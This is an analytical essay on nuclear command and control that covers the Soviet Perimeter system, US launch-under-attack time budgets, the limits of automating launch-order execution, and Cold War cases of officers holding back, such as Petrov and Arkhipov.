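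The alternative also depended on enough missiles surviving to obey the order, a chance included in *s* in the arithmetic above. Danilevich said that planners thought a tenth of the original arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. If they were right, the scheme could have worked despite heavy losses. But Surikov said that the best-informed Soviet officials did not trust their missiles and control systems to survive an attack. A leader who shared their view had little reason to wait, even with Perimeter.

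Bypassing the normal chain created its own dangers. In that chain, duty officers at two command posts assessed a warning, and the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff advised the leader. The officers in the bunker would have had little information beyond their sensor readings and the loss of contact with Moscow. A single nuclear explosion near the capital, from an accident or a limited attack, might have both set off the sensors and cut the lines. Danilevich said that if the Americans had ever fired just one weapon, the leaders would have met to discuss what to do, despite their public threats of an all-out response. There is no sign of a smaller option in the accounts of Perimeter, whose rockets were to transmit an order to launch every remaining missile.

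Perimeter's main protection against accidents was that it stayed off outside a crisis. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could trigger it, this was Korobushin's whole answer. Kataev then remarked, in the same conversation, that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had kept somebody on duty every night. Had the leadership agreed, it might have had grounds to leave the system on for months. (Danilevich remembered great tension in those years, but said that nobody in the General Staff expected an imminent attack.)

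Perimeter was clearly safer than firing on warning in one respect: a false radar picture could not set it off, because it required explosions on Soviet soil. It is harder to say how much protection the officers in the bunker added. If they were certain to fire, they were no check on a mistake. But the more likely they were to refuse, the less a leader in Moscow could count on retaliation, and the more pressure he would face to fire early.

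The United States faced the same problem but relied more on people. According to Blair, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s some American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Perimeter tested for nearly the same conditions. The American arrangement needed no sensors or special rockets, but it gave several officers a standing authority that they might misuse or use in error. The Soviet system withheld that authority until somebody in Moscow released it, which probably suited a government reluctant to trust its generals with it in peacetime.

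### What Russian officials have said since

Korobushin spoke of the system in the present tense in 1992, a year after the Soviet Union collapsed. Danilevich thought automatic retaliation no longer mattered, because better warning and faster missiles gave a group of leaders time to confer. Timoshenko later wrote in the newspaper *Komsomolskaya Pravda* that Russia had taken Perimeter off combat duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of the START I arms-reduction treaty.

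It is doubtful that Perimeter went out of service in 1995. Colonel General Viktor Yesin, a retired officer, told the Russian weekly *Zvezda* in November 2018 that the system "is functioning, and it is even improved". Yesin had led the main staff of the missile force from 1994 to 1996, so he would have known if it had been taken out of service then. The head of the missile force, Sergei Karakayev, confirmed in 2011 that it was in operation. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News, for *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that it was "on lower alert".

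Yesin was less confident about what Perimeter could achieve. He said that by the time it was used, Russia would have few weapons left to launch, only those that had survived the first strike. Russian Defense Policy notes that he did not mention sensors or explain how anyone would switch the system on, so his statement does not settle the old argument about what triggers it. Russian politicians, meanwhile, no longer treat the subject as secret. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in an online exchange with Donald Trump, who announced on 1 August that he had ordered two American submarines to move in response.

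## How much time could automation save?

A faster transmission chain matters most to a country that wants to fire its land-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them, an option called launch under attack. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as carrying out the nuclear war plan after sensors have warned of an attack and before the first warhead lands, according to declassified records collected by the National Security Archive (2019). Planners wrote the option into the war plan in October 1979, at first for Minuteman missiles alone, and added bombers and submarines in the 1980s. An American president using this option has a deadline for ordering the launch, whereas Perimeter may have let Soviet leaders wait.

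### The time budget

A missile fired from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Warning teams, briefers, the command centre and the missile crews all need part of that time, and the president gets what is left:

*time to decide = warning time − assessment − briefing − transmission − crew action − fly-out*

Warning time here is the time from the enemy's launch to the first explosion. Fly-out is the time American missiles need to leave their silos and get clear. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives the fullest public figures, in a minute-by-minute timeline by a former Minuteman launch officer.

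| Step | Minutes after Russian launch | Minutes used |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch and warning teams assess it | 0–4 | 4 |
| Officers reach the president, call in advisers and give a briefing | 4–10 | 6 |
| The president decides | 10–17 | 7 |
| The president gives the order and proves their identity; the command centre formats and sends the message | 17–20 | 3 |
| Crews check the order, aim and unlock the missiles, and send the launch signal | 20–22 | 2 |
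| The missiles leave their silos in a timed salvo | 22–27 | 5 |

Russian warheads begin to land between minutes 27 and 30. If the first land at minute 27, seven minutes are left for the decision (27 − 4 − 6 − 3 − 2 − 5 = 7).

Other estimates range widely. Lewis's 2016 timeline for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, starts with about 30 minutes and leaves the president two or three at best. Lewis stresses how long it takes to establish that the attack is real, which may explain most of the difference from Blair's estimate. Blair's president starts deliberating at minute 10, but the ground radars may not confirm the satellite warning until minute 15. A president who waited for the radar reports before considering a launch could have only two minutes left, which is close to Lewis's result. At the other extreme, Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear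 De-alerting Debate*, quote an estimate of at most twelve minutes.

The figures for the later steps agree better, but largely because they come from Blair. The Congressional Research Service quotes his estimates that the war room would act in "a minute or so", Minuteman missiles would fire in two minutes and submarines in 15. Knight-Boyle gives nearly identical numbers and cites Blair's timeline for the Minuteman figure.

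### What a faster chain could return

If machines instantly did everything after the president's identity check, they would save four minutes in Blair's timeline, two of formatting and sending and two of crew work. The president would then have 11 minutes instead of seven. The Congressional Research Service quotes rounder estimates, which imply a saving of three minutes. Three or four extra minutes would at least double the president's time on Lewis's figures, but would add at most a third on the twelve-minute estimate.

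Those are upper limits, since equipment takes time to work. Automating transmission also would not shorten the larger blocks in the time budget. Assessment and briefing take ten minutes before there is any order to send, and the five-minute salvo has no human step to remove because the launches already follow a programmed sequence.

Automation may have had more time to save in the past. In the 1970s the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas studied launch on warning, another name for much the same option. Its report, now in the National Security Archive collection, allowed crews 11 minutes to receive, decode, authenticate and carry out an order, and a further four to decode messages and send the launch command. If those 15 minutes replaced the two that Blair now allows for the crews, the process would take longer than the time available, even with no time for the president to decide.

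But much of that delay was deliberate. The Air Force had changed its doctrine to lengthen the crews' part from six minutes to 11, so that no crew would try to launch before all the others were ready. It could have recovered those five minutes by changing the rule. Blair, who was on launch duty in the early 1970s, told the Archive that the study was wrong and that launching took three minutes at most. By 1975 analysts at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force, thought Minuteman missiles could reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. In Blair's 2019 timeline, the first missiles leave their silos five minutes after the president starts to give the order, and they still have to climb. The process seems to have become only slightly faster, if at all, in more than 40 years.

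### Submarines gain the most and need it least

In theory, automation would save far more time on submarines. Blair's rounder estimates give 16 minutes from the president's order to the first submarine launch, and the timeline implies 17 to 22. The figure is uncertain, since Brown and Lewis allow 12 minutes for the submarine's launch process. Some of the time is spent on physical work, such as bringing the boat to launch depth, which better software would not remove.

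The president would gain hardly any of the time saved anyway. In Blair's timeline, submarines begin firing between minutes 35 and 40, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and this delay does no harm if the submarines are safe. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study required by Congress, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) judged submarines on patrol to be highly survivable. They also noted that a submarine under threat can take steps to protect itself, unlike a missile in a silo, which cannot move.

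A submarine still needs an order, and the order has to go out before an attack destroys the command centres or kills the president. If the attack hits the command centres at minute 27, the president has 27 − 4 − 6 − 3 = 14 minutes to decide. Instant formatting and sending would make it 16. Automation would therefore save about two minutes rather than the apparent 16 or more. By the same calculation, a president willing to leave the Minuteman missiles in their silos and rely on submarines would already have seven more minutes to decide than one who was not. That is nearly twice the time that full automation could add to the decision on a Minuteman launch, and it needs no new equipment.

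The president would have much less time if the attack came from close by. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive in half the usual time. With 15 minutes of warning and Blair's other figures, the president would have two minutes to get an order out of the command centre, and instant transmission would raise that to four. If those missiles were aimed at the silos, the time to decide would be minus five minutes, so saving four minutes would still not make a launch possible.

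Pentagon analysts reached a similar conclusion in 1981. They considered an attack in which Soviet missiles hit American command centres 3.5 minutes after the first one left the water. They found that no combination of equipment and procedures was fast enough to assess the warning, get a decision and send the order in that time. Blair adds that stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines offshore would probably reach their targets undetected, which would leave no warning time at all.

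A more resilient transmission chain would help more here than a faster one because, as with Perimeter, a president who could still retaliate later would have less reason to fire early. Chambers and colleagues recommended resilient communications and backup command posts for this part of the system, but did not recommend faster transmission.

### Would the president use the time to think?

There is a reasonable case for shortening transmission to give the president more time to decide. Lewis writes that a president who discovered a false alarm after giving the order could not countermand it. The time officers spend sending and checking the message therefore doesn't help the president, though extra time before the order might. The Obama administration accepted the general aim in its 2010 nuclear review, which, according to Brown and Lewis, promised unspecified investments in command and control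 to give the president as much time as possible.

The value of the extra minutes depends on what would happen in them. They might, for example, give advisers time to join the call. Blair reported in Arms Control Today's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* that, during exercises and real alerts over the previous decade, notification often failed to reach key advisers in time. Sometimes none of them joined the call, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. Four more minutes could bring in a defence secretary who would otherwise have missed the decision, but a better way of reaching advisers would achieve the same thing without changing how the launch order is transmitted.

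The extra time would be less useful for exposing a false alarm. By minute 15 in Blair's timeline, both the satellite and radar reports have arrived, and the next hard evidence is an explosion on American soil. Moving the deadline from minute 17 to minute 21 would mostly give the president longer to consider the same evidence. It could still help the president choose between a large strike and a small one, or ask how many people each would kill.

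Given more time, a president might also simply decide later, under the same pressure. Ronald Reagan recalled in his memoirs that he would have six minutes to respond to "a blip on a radar scope", and wondered how anyone could apply reason at such a time. Ten minutes would probably not have satisfied him. A 1978 Pentagon study concluded that a president could decide to retaliate within a few minutes but should not, as a matter of policy, have to. Chambers and colleagues list other causes of bad decisions that a longer deadline would not fix, including groupthink and too much information. The easiest improvement they found was to prepare the president's advisers properly, since most of them have had very little exposure to this kind of decision.

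The president might not get the minutes saved, either. Warning teams might use them to check their data, which could be a better use. An enemy could cancel the gain by moving a submarine closer or building faster missiles. Hersman, Brewer and Claeys (2020), in *NC3*, expect warning times for some attacks to shrink. Military planners could also respond to a faster chain by relying more on launch under attack. A 1968 Strategic Air Command history provides a partial precedent. The command's planners thought that firing on warning was the best military answer to one type of Soviet attack, but considered it politically unacceptable. They expected the objections to weaken as warning systems improved and the procedures for getting a decision became "more streamlined". Launch under attack entered the war plan 11 years later. Other things had changed by then, including Soviet missile accuracy, so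 faster procedures were at most part of the reason. But the planners saw faster procedures as a way to make quick firing acceptable, and do not seem to have intended them to give the president longer to think.

In Blair's timeline, any minutes saved would come from the time officers spend preparing the message and crews spend checking it, and each step removed also removes a check. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Software might have kept the two kinds of message apart, or it might have passed the error on to every crew within seconds, leaving less time to catch it.

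The exchange is awkward because the crews' time and the president's time protect against different mistakes. Missile crews do not see the warning data, so they cannot correct a president who has been fooled by a false alarm, but they can stop an order that the president never gave. Taking two minutes from the crews to give to the president would therefore weaken the defence against false orders while only modestly improving the defence against bad decisions.

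### Giving up the deadline

Several proposals would give the president hours or days to decide. Brown and Lewis want the president to issue new guidance telling the military to plan on holding back its nuclear forces for days or longer before any retaliation. Some weapons would stay on alert, but their purpose would be to survive while the government confirmed that an attack had happened and determined how large it was and who was responsible.

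James Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning organisation, has suggested an option between the two. *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) calls it "decide under attack". The president would give an order at once, but submarines, bombers already in the air and any surviving land-based missiles would wait a few hours before carrying it out. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the retaliation would go ahead if the attack was real and the president had died. The president could still choose an immediate launch if there was no doubt about the attack.

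Winnefeld's plan gains time by deliberately slowing execution, and a delay of three hours would be 45 times the four minutes that automation might save. One weakness is that after a president starts the process, silence leads to a launch, as in the version of Perimeter that the Soviet Union rejected. Winnefeld replies that the odds of a disaster are minuscule, because it would require a false warning, a presidential order, and the loss of either the president or the whole command system, all at the wrong moment. The odds might be higher than he allows, because the three events need not be independent. He says that a cyber attack might produce a false warning, and the same attack might also cut the links needed to cancel the order.

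Defenders of launch under attack think giving it up would do more harm than good. Chambers and colleagues argue that Russia would be more optimistic about a surprise attack if it could be sure of catching the missiles in their silos. They also object to physical changes that make missiles slower to fire, because both sides might race to undo those changes in a crisis. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* defends the posture as a way to protect the missiles and deter an attack on them.

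The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Brown and Lewis also worry about physical changes, so they propose new guidance instead. Chambers and colleagues say that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch under attack, and that a president would feel strong pressure to use it only if a massive attack seemed likely to destroy most of the force. They consider such an attack the least likely of the situations they studied. In the more probable ones, such as a regional war in which an enemy has used a few nuclear weapons, the president would have hours or days, and saving a few minutes in transmission would hardly matter.

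Even the deterrence argument mainly supports keeping the option, and on Blair's figures the present chain already provides it against missiles fired from Russia. If Russian planners already have to assume that Minuteman missiles could start leaving their silos five minutes after the president gives the order, cutting that to one minute would probably not deter them much more.

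## What would careful and rigid execution of an order mean?

Besides speed, automation offers uniformity, meaning that every crew or launcher would treat an order in the same way. This requires execution to be both careful and rigid. Execution is careful if every required check takes place every time. A launcher that fires on any signal at the right frequency is not careful, even though it is rigid. Execution is rigid if the same valid order always leads to the same action, without delay, reinterpretation or refusal. A crew that verifies every character of a message and then decides to wait for news is careful but not rigid.

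### Making every check

Careful execution of a launch order involves checking that the message is in the standard format, is genuine, has arrived in full, and has reached the right unit. Each check catches a different fault. If static wipes out the launch time, the message may still be genuine, but nobody can carry it out. An order meant for another squadron can be genuine and complete, but it does not apply to the crew that received it.

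American crews work from a checklist. In a demonstration at Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, missile officers confirmed each step aloud (Stars and Stripes, 2025), which lets one officer notice when the other skips a line, if both are paying attention. In 2013 a missile unit at Minot, North Dakota, earned a "D" in a test of launch operations, and its commanders took 17 of about 150 launch officers off duty, according to the defence website IDGA. The grade alone does not show which steps went wrong, but a computer would not skip a step because it was tired or bored.

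A check can also take place every time and protect nothing. Blair (2015) says that before 1977 Minuteman crews had to set a panel to eight zeroes before their missiles would accept a launch command, and that every crew knew this code. The Air Force denied this in a document prepared for Congress. If Blair is right, the crews performed the step faithfully, but it kept nobody out. A computer would have done no better, because the weakness was the choice of code.

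### Acting the same way everywhere

The Air Force already tries to make its human crews rigid. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article published by a Minuteman wing, Wiese explains that the two-vote rule is meant partly to let other crews override a crew that tries to block an authorised launch. The programme that screens people for nuclear duty weeds out both those who might launch without an order and those who are less likely to turn their keys when they get one.

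Rigidity can restrain officers who would do more than their orders allow. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans at RAND in the early 1960s, told The Real News Network about a major who commanded ten nuclear-armed aircraft at Kunsan in South Korea. The major's orders forbade him to launch them on his own initiative, but he said he would if he thought they were in danger. The pilots were supposed to turn back unless a further order came. The major expected most of them to do so, and added that if one went on to its target, "they might as well all go". A machine following his written orders would have kept the aircraft on the ground.

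Nobody can carry out an order rigidly unless it is fully specified. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how an ordinary command such as "Take and hold this island" is broken into many smaller orders as it passes down the ranks. Each level decides how to do its part, and two good units might do it quite differently. A nuclear launch order leaves much less to decide, because it names a strike plan prepared in advance. *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* (Harvey, 2019) calls the president's Cold War choice among such plans a "multiple choice test". Once the president has chosen a plan, most of the remaining steps are mechanical enough for a machine to carry out.

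### What the rules cannot sort

An order may be genuine and sound, genuine but wrong, or false. Crews or machines may carry out each kind or fail to, which gives six outcomes.

| Order | Carried out | Not carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine and sound | Intended result | Failure of "always" |
| False | Failure of "never" | Intended result |
| Genuine, but mistaken or unlawful | Every check passes, and the result may be a catastrophe or a crime | Technically a failure of "always", but possibly the better outcome |

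Rules can separate genuine orders from false ones, since a machine can accept only messages whose codes match. It will go wrong only if someone has stolen the codes, the equipment is faulty, or an official sends a valid message by mistake.

Stricter rules would not help with a genuine order that is wrong. Suppose the president chooses the same strike plan on two occasions, once because an attack is under way and once because a computer fault has produced a false warning of one. A launch order apparently includes no reason for the strike, so the two messages would differ only in the launch time and the day's codes, and any rule applied only to the message would treat them alike.

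Engineers could write a rule that requires something besides the order, as Soviet engineers did when they made their network wait for a "missile attack" signal. But that rule would not have stopped a leader deceived by a false alarm, because the same false alarm would have satisfied the rule.

In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?* (2019), Paul Davis, a RAND researcher and former Pentagon official, argues that a launch decision needs to be legitimate, rational and well informed. He thinks some people in the field have worried about this, but that American engineers have mostly worked on carrying out whatever the president decides. He quotes Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, who said the system "is designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

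### How Strategic Command measures the link

The American military tries to measure how reliably its crews execute orders. Strategic Command's instruction SI 526-01, dated June 2020, sets out how the armed services should test nuclear weapon systems and report the results. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy under freedom-of-information law, and its director examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026).

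The instruction defines the reliability of "command and control procedures" as the probability that crews will receive a valid emergency action message and do everything necessary to commit a weapon when directed. The clock runs from the transmission of the message to the release of the weapon. In between come receipt, decoding, authentication and unlocking, and the crew has to finish within a time limit. The services must estimate both the chance that the message arrives and the chance that the crew then acts correctly:

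*procedure reliability = chance of receiving the message × chance of completing every action in time, once received*

Automating the crew's work could raise only the chance that a message, once received, is acted on correctly. Suppose, with invented figures, that messages get through 86 percent of the time and that crews who receive one act correctly 99 percent of the time. Overall reliability is then about 85 percent, and a perfect machine would raise it to 86 percent. If the two figures were swapped, the same machine would raise it to 99 percent. The real figures are classified, so outsiders cannot tell which case is closer to the truth.

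The measure covers only part of the table above. It starts from a valid message, so accepting a forgery would not lower a crew's score. Refusing a valid order because it was plainly illegal would presumably count as a failure. A machine that obeyed every valid message would therefore get a perfect score as long as its receiver worked.

Hayes's main criticism is that planners do not combine this measure with the reliability of the weapons. To estimate the damage from a strike, they first work out each weapon's chance of arriving:

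*chance of arrival = survival before launch × weapon reliability × penetration of defences × (1 − chance of striking terrain on the way)*

They then multiply the result by the chance that an arriving weapon does the desired damage. The calculation has no term for the possibility that nobody received the order or acted on it. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90 percent of the time and its crew receives and executes a valid order 85 percent of the time, so the real chance of committing a working weapon is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 percent.

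That arithmetic suits a submarine, which has only one crew. It fits Minuteman missiles less well, because any two of a squadron's five crews can launch them. If each crew independently had an 85 percent chance of success, at least two would succeed 99.8 percent of the time, and the combined figure would be almost 90 percent again. But if the failures came from jamming that cut off all five crews together, the whole squadron would fail to launch 15 percent of the time. A planner therefore needs to know whether crews fail independently or together, which multiplying two averages would hide.

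Hayes also fears that inflated figures could make commanders, especially a president, more willing to use nuclear weapons. This is more speculative, because a president in a crisis seems unlikely to base a decision on the difference between 77 and 90 percent. Planners, though, might well assign weapons differently if they knew about the difference.

His doubts about testing are harder to dismiss. In 2019 General John Hyten, then head of Strategic Command, told Congress that he had not lost contact with the nuclear force once in 27 months, all of them in peacetime, but that he could not really explain why the system worked so well. The instruction similarly grades the radio link between launch aircraft and missile silos by its connectivity, with 99 percent counting as satisfactory and less than 96 percent as unacceptable. Hayes recalls that Ashton Carter, later defence secretary, argued in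 the 1980s that no single percentage could describe the chance of getting a message through in a nuclear war, because it would change from minute to minute as stations were lost and backup generators ran out of fuel.

Automated execution would be easier to test than human execution in one respect, because a machine that followed fixed rules would respond to the same inputs in war as it had in the test, although war would change the inputs. Hayes points out that human operators would try to improvise under attack, and that nobody can realistically rehearse this in peacetime without undermining the procedures that prevent unauthorised launches. A rigid machine would remove that uncertainty, but it would also rule out improvisation that might have got a genuine order through.

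### Protecting the order and checking it

Torges sorts the safeguards in nuclear command into three types. Integrity of command means that forces act only on genuine orders, which authentication codes and well-protected equipment are meant to ensure. Containment means that one compromised part of the system can misdirect only some of the force. Soundness of command means that someone checks the orders given at the top. The check can come from a second person who must agree before the force is committed, or from subordinates who may refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

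He writes about military AI in general. He worries that as machines replace officers, a hacker, coup plotter or faulty AI system that controls the top of the network will control everything below it. He looks to nuclear command for remedies because it has long faced the problem of very few people controlling overwhelming force.

In the table's terms, integrity guards against false orders, containment limits the damage when integrity fails, and only soundness addresses a genuine order that is wrong. Rigid execution rules out refusal by subordinates, but not a requirement for a second person's consent, since a machine can check for two people's codes. Paul Davis suggests that a president who wants to use nuclear weapons first should need the agreement of an independent authority, such as the defence secretary or congressional leaders, unless Congress has already consented. Software could enforce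 this, but the second person would still have to make the judgement. Automation threatens containment more than soundness, because identical software in every squadron could create a common-mode failure.

Torges expects commanders to welcome integrity and containment, because both protect their control of the force. But soundness limits what commanders can do, and they usually have to agree to introduce it. American policy on military AI seems to fit this pattern. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), a presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for systems that are reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable, and gives the Pentagon 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. As reported, these demands are mostly about AI obeying its commanders, and none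 requires a check on the commanders' orders.

Torges's claim needs a qualification, because not all commanders want the same control. Coded locks on weapons protect the president's authority, which makes them an integrity safeguard, yet the armed services resisted them. Ellsberg recalled strong opposition in the Air Force. The Navy, which feared losing contact with its submarines, held out until the 1990s. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, noted that thousands of naval weapons still had no such locks about 30 years after the first ones appeared. The officers saw that the locks might prevent them from firing when they thought it necessary. People welcome safeguards that protect their own authority, but they may resist those that limit it.

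Improvised checks on soundness can also damage integrity. During the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told officers at the Pentagon not to act on an unexpected nuclear order from President Nixon until they had checked with him or with Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state. *Loose Cannons* (Blair 2020) asks who was really in charge. Paul Davis adds that Schlesinger later said he had wanted to guard against "hotheaded free-lancers" in the White House, which would mean he was confirming that orders came from the president rather than checking the president's own orders. A formal rule requiring two people's consent would avoid this confusion, since everyone would know in advance whose agreement was needed.

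### Fixed rules or learned software

Fixed rules suit the task of accepting and executing an order because engineers can specify the correct behaviour exactly. They can then use mathematical proof to check more than testing can, since tests try only a sample of possible messages. *Formal Methods for NC3 Systems* (Wick, 2020) recommends doing this in two stages. Engineers first prove that the rules for exchanging messages have the desired properties, for example that the system always eventually becomes ready to receive data again. They then prove that the program follows those rules. Together the two proofs cover every possible input, including combinations of faults that no tester thought to try. Wick's company, Galois, used this approach on parts of Amazon's cloud storage, and the proofs run again whenever a programmer changes the code.

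Such a proof depends on assumptions, for example that the hardware behaves as expected and that nobody has tampered with the software. In 2020 Wick considered verifying everything from the hardware up a laudable goal but beyond most projects. A proof also shows only that a program does what its specification requires, so a proven launch program would still carry out a mistaken order.

Wick asks designers for a precise, machine-readable description of how the system should behave. This is easy to write for a program that compares two codes. Wick does not discuss machine learning, but a program that had learned to recognise suspicious launch orders would be hard to describe this way, because somebody would have to define "suspicious" exactly, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a learned program.

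Training data would be another problem. No president has ever sent a wartime launch order through this chain, so the examples would all come from exercises and simulations. The first real order would arrive in conditions unlike most of the training, perhaps with half the network down, and the program might flag the message as a result. It would also be difficult to promise the same action everywhere. Even a learned program that always gives the same output for the same input would receive signals that differ in noise and timing, and engineers would find it hard to rule out that some trivial difference would change the result.

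The official measures are not ready for learned software either. Hayes notes that SI 526-01 has no provision for an AI system's error rates or for its resistance to deliberately misleading inputs, though Strategic Command may have revised the instruction since 2020. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues more broadly that AI is entering nuclear systems before the safety frameworks exist.

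The best argument for learned software is that it can adapt, whereas fixed rules handle only the situations their designers foresaw. This is why finding a route through a damaged network is a more promising job for machine learning. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point describes how an adaptable military AI might act alone when the stakes were low and the action reversible. Otherwise it could hand the choice to a person, hold, or abort, and it would become more cautious as its confidence in its inputs fell. A nuclear launch is about as irreversible as an action can be, so under this scheme the choice would always go to a person. Designers could reply that the president has already approved the strike, but then the machine would only have to check whether the approval is genuine, and a fixed rule does that better.

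### Changing or cancelling an order

The transmission chain has to carry orders to cancel or stop an attack as well as orders to launch one. According to Cortino and Murphy, the Pentagon's definition of force direction includes terminating and disabling nuclear weapons, and Harvey lists messages to cease hostilities among those the system must deliver. In principle, a rigid machine could handle a cancellation, since it is another order and the machine would execute it just as promptly.

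The first difficulty is leaving the president time to reconsider. If a launch happens *d* minutes after the president starts to give the order, and a cancellation takes *c* minutes to reach the crews and take effect, the president has *d* − *c* minutes to reconsider. In Blair's 2019 timeline, *d* is five minutes. A cancellation would need about three minutes to reach the crews, who would then have to check it, so the president would have under two minutes. With instant transmission and execution, *d* and *c* would both shrink to the minute needed to check the president's identity, leaving no time to reconsider. A fast, rigid chain therefore allows a change of mind only if the order contains a deliberate delay, which the launch time in the message could provide.

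A cancellation is also harder to deliver than a launch order, because it has to reach every unit, while a launch order can achieve most of its purpose if most units receive it. With ten units and an independent 95 percent chance of reaching each one, the chance of missing at least one is about 40 percent. A rigid machine that missed the cancellation would launch on schedule, whereas a crew that had heard a rumour of a false alarm might hesitate or try to call headquarters.

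Designers must also decide how strictly to authenticate a cancellation. A check as strict as the one for launch orders would reject a garbled cancellation and let the strike go ahead, while a looser check might let an enemy stop a genuine strike with a forgery. When Ellsberg studied the bomber force, it had no authenticated stop order, even though the aircraft needed hours to reach the Soviet Union. The usual explanation was that the Soviets might learn the code. Air Force officers gave him another reason, that the president might get "cold feet" or accept a Soviet surrender when the officers wanted to go on and win. If they were candid, they wanted a force so rigid that even the president could not interrupt it. Bombers now have two-way links that, according to Harvey, let commanders recall them before they strike.

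A rigid system needs a rule, written before the war, for what happens when a new strike plan arrives while the old one is half complete. Harvey thinks future presidents are likely to face an "essay test", a limited nuclear war in which they would want to consult allies, ask about casualties, and perhaps negotiate with the enemy. The existing system was built for rapid execution with short messages. Automating that part more thoroughly would speed up the execution of preset options but would not help a president work out a response to a limited war.

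Once a missile has left its silo, no order can stop it. Test missiles carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio, but armed missiles do not. Allen and Levin (2024), in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, explain that this was deliberate, for fear of sabotage. General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, objected that a self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapons. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, a technology executive, argue that modern encryption has overcome this objection, and want a secure link to let the president abort a launch.

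Frankel had made a similar proposal in 1990. He argued that an enemy would have practically no chance of guessing a long random code in the few attempts the missile allowed. He worried more about espionage, so he proposed spreading the codes among several sites so that no thief could disable the whole force. He also wanted the weapon visibly destroyed in space, not just disarmed, because the country under the missile's path would need proof.

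An abort link could help a president deceived by a false warning more than faster transmission could. In Blair's timeline, American missiles start leaving their silos at minute 22, and the supposed Russian warheads are due between minutes 27 and 30. If nothing had exploded by minute 30, the president would know that the warning was false, and the first American warheads would still be about 20 minutes from their targets. But Russian satellites would have seen the launch by then, and Russian leaders would face their own deadline. They would have to trust an American promise to destroy hundreds of missiles already in flight. An abort link is much more convincing as a safeguard against a single missile launched by accident.

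## What does human judgement in the chain contribute?

A crew that obeys every valid order adds no judgement to the chain, and a reliable machine could replace it without loss. People are a safeguard only if they would stop or delay some orders that a machine would carry out, and if those orders were mostly bad. The usual evidence that people would do this is three Cold War incidents in which an officer held back. Only one involved a launch order, and the evidence for that incident is the weakest.

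### Petrov, Arkhipov and Okinawa

On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that his training had led him to expect a massive first strike, so an attack with five missiles made little sense. He also did not fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radars had picked up nothing after several minutes. A rare alignment of sunlight, high clouds and the satellites' orbits had caused the false alarm.

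The evidence for this incident is good, because Petrov's commander, General Yury Votintsev, confirmed it in the 1990s and the cause makes technical sense. How close it came to war is less certain, since other officers would have assessed the warning after Petrov and the Soviet leaders would still have had to decide how to respond. Petrov was judging a warning and never handled an order. He could compare one set of sensors with another, and both with his idea of what a real attack would look like, whereas a missile crew can make neither comparison.

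American warning officers seem to have had less freedom to deliberate. Blair writes that in the two most frightening American false alarms, the crews took eight minutes to cancel the alert when the rules allowed three, and their superiors fired them immediately.

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small explosive charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface. It carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Orlov said that Savitsky then controlled his temper, consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, and decided to surface. Arkhipov, speaking in 1997, described a dangerous moment after the submarine surfaced,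 when American aircraft flew low over it and fired past it. The confrontation and the torpedo are well attested. In the popular version, three officers had to agree before firing and Arkhipov cast the only vote against, but that vote is not well attested.

B-59 had received no order to fire, but Arkhipov's calm mattered because the officers apparently could have used the weapon anyway. A lock that opened only with a code from Moscow would have been more dependable protection than a level-headed colleague, so the incident supports the case for machinery at least as much as the case for human judgement.

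John Bordne, who had served with an American cruise missile unit on Okinawa, said that a coded launch order did arrive there on 28 October 1962 and that the codes matched. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his story in 2015. According to Bordne, the senior officer, Captain William Bassett, noticed that American forces were not at the highest alert level, which a launch required, and that most of the targets were outside the Soviet Union. Bassett asked headquarters to repeat the message and received the same order. When a lieutenant at another launch site wanted to go ahead, Bassett sent two armed men to stop him. Bassett then telephoned headquarters and demanded that it either raise the alert level or cancel the launch, and headquarters cancelled the launch.

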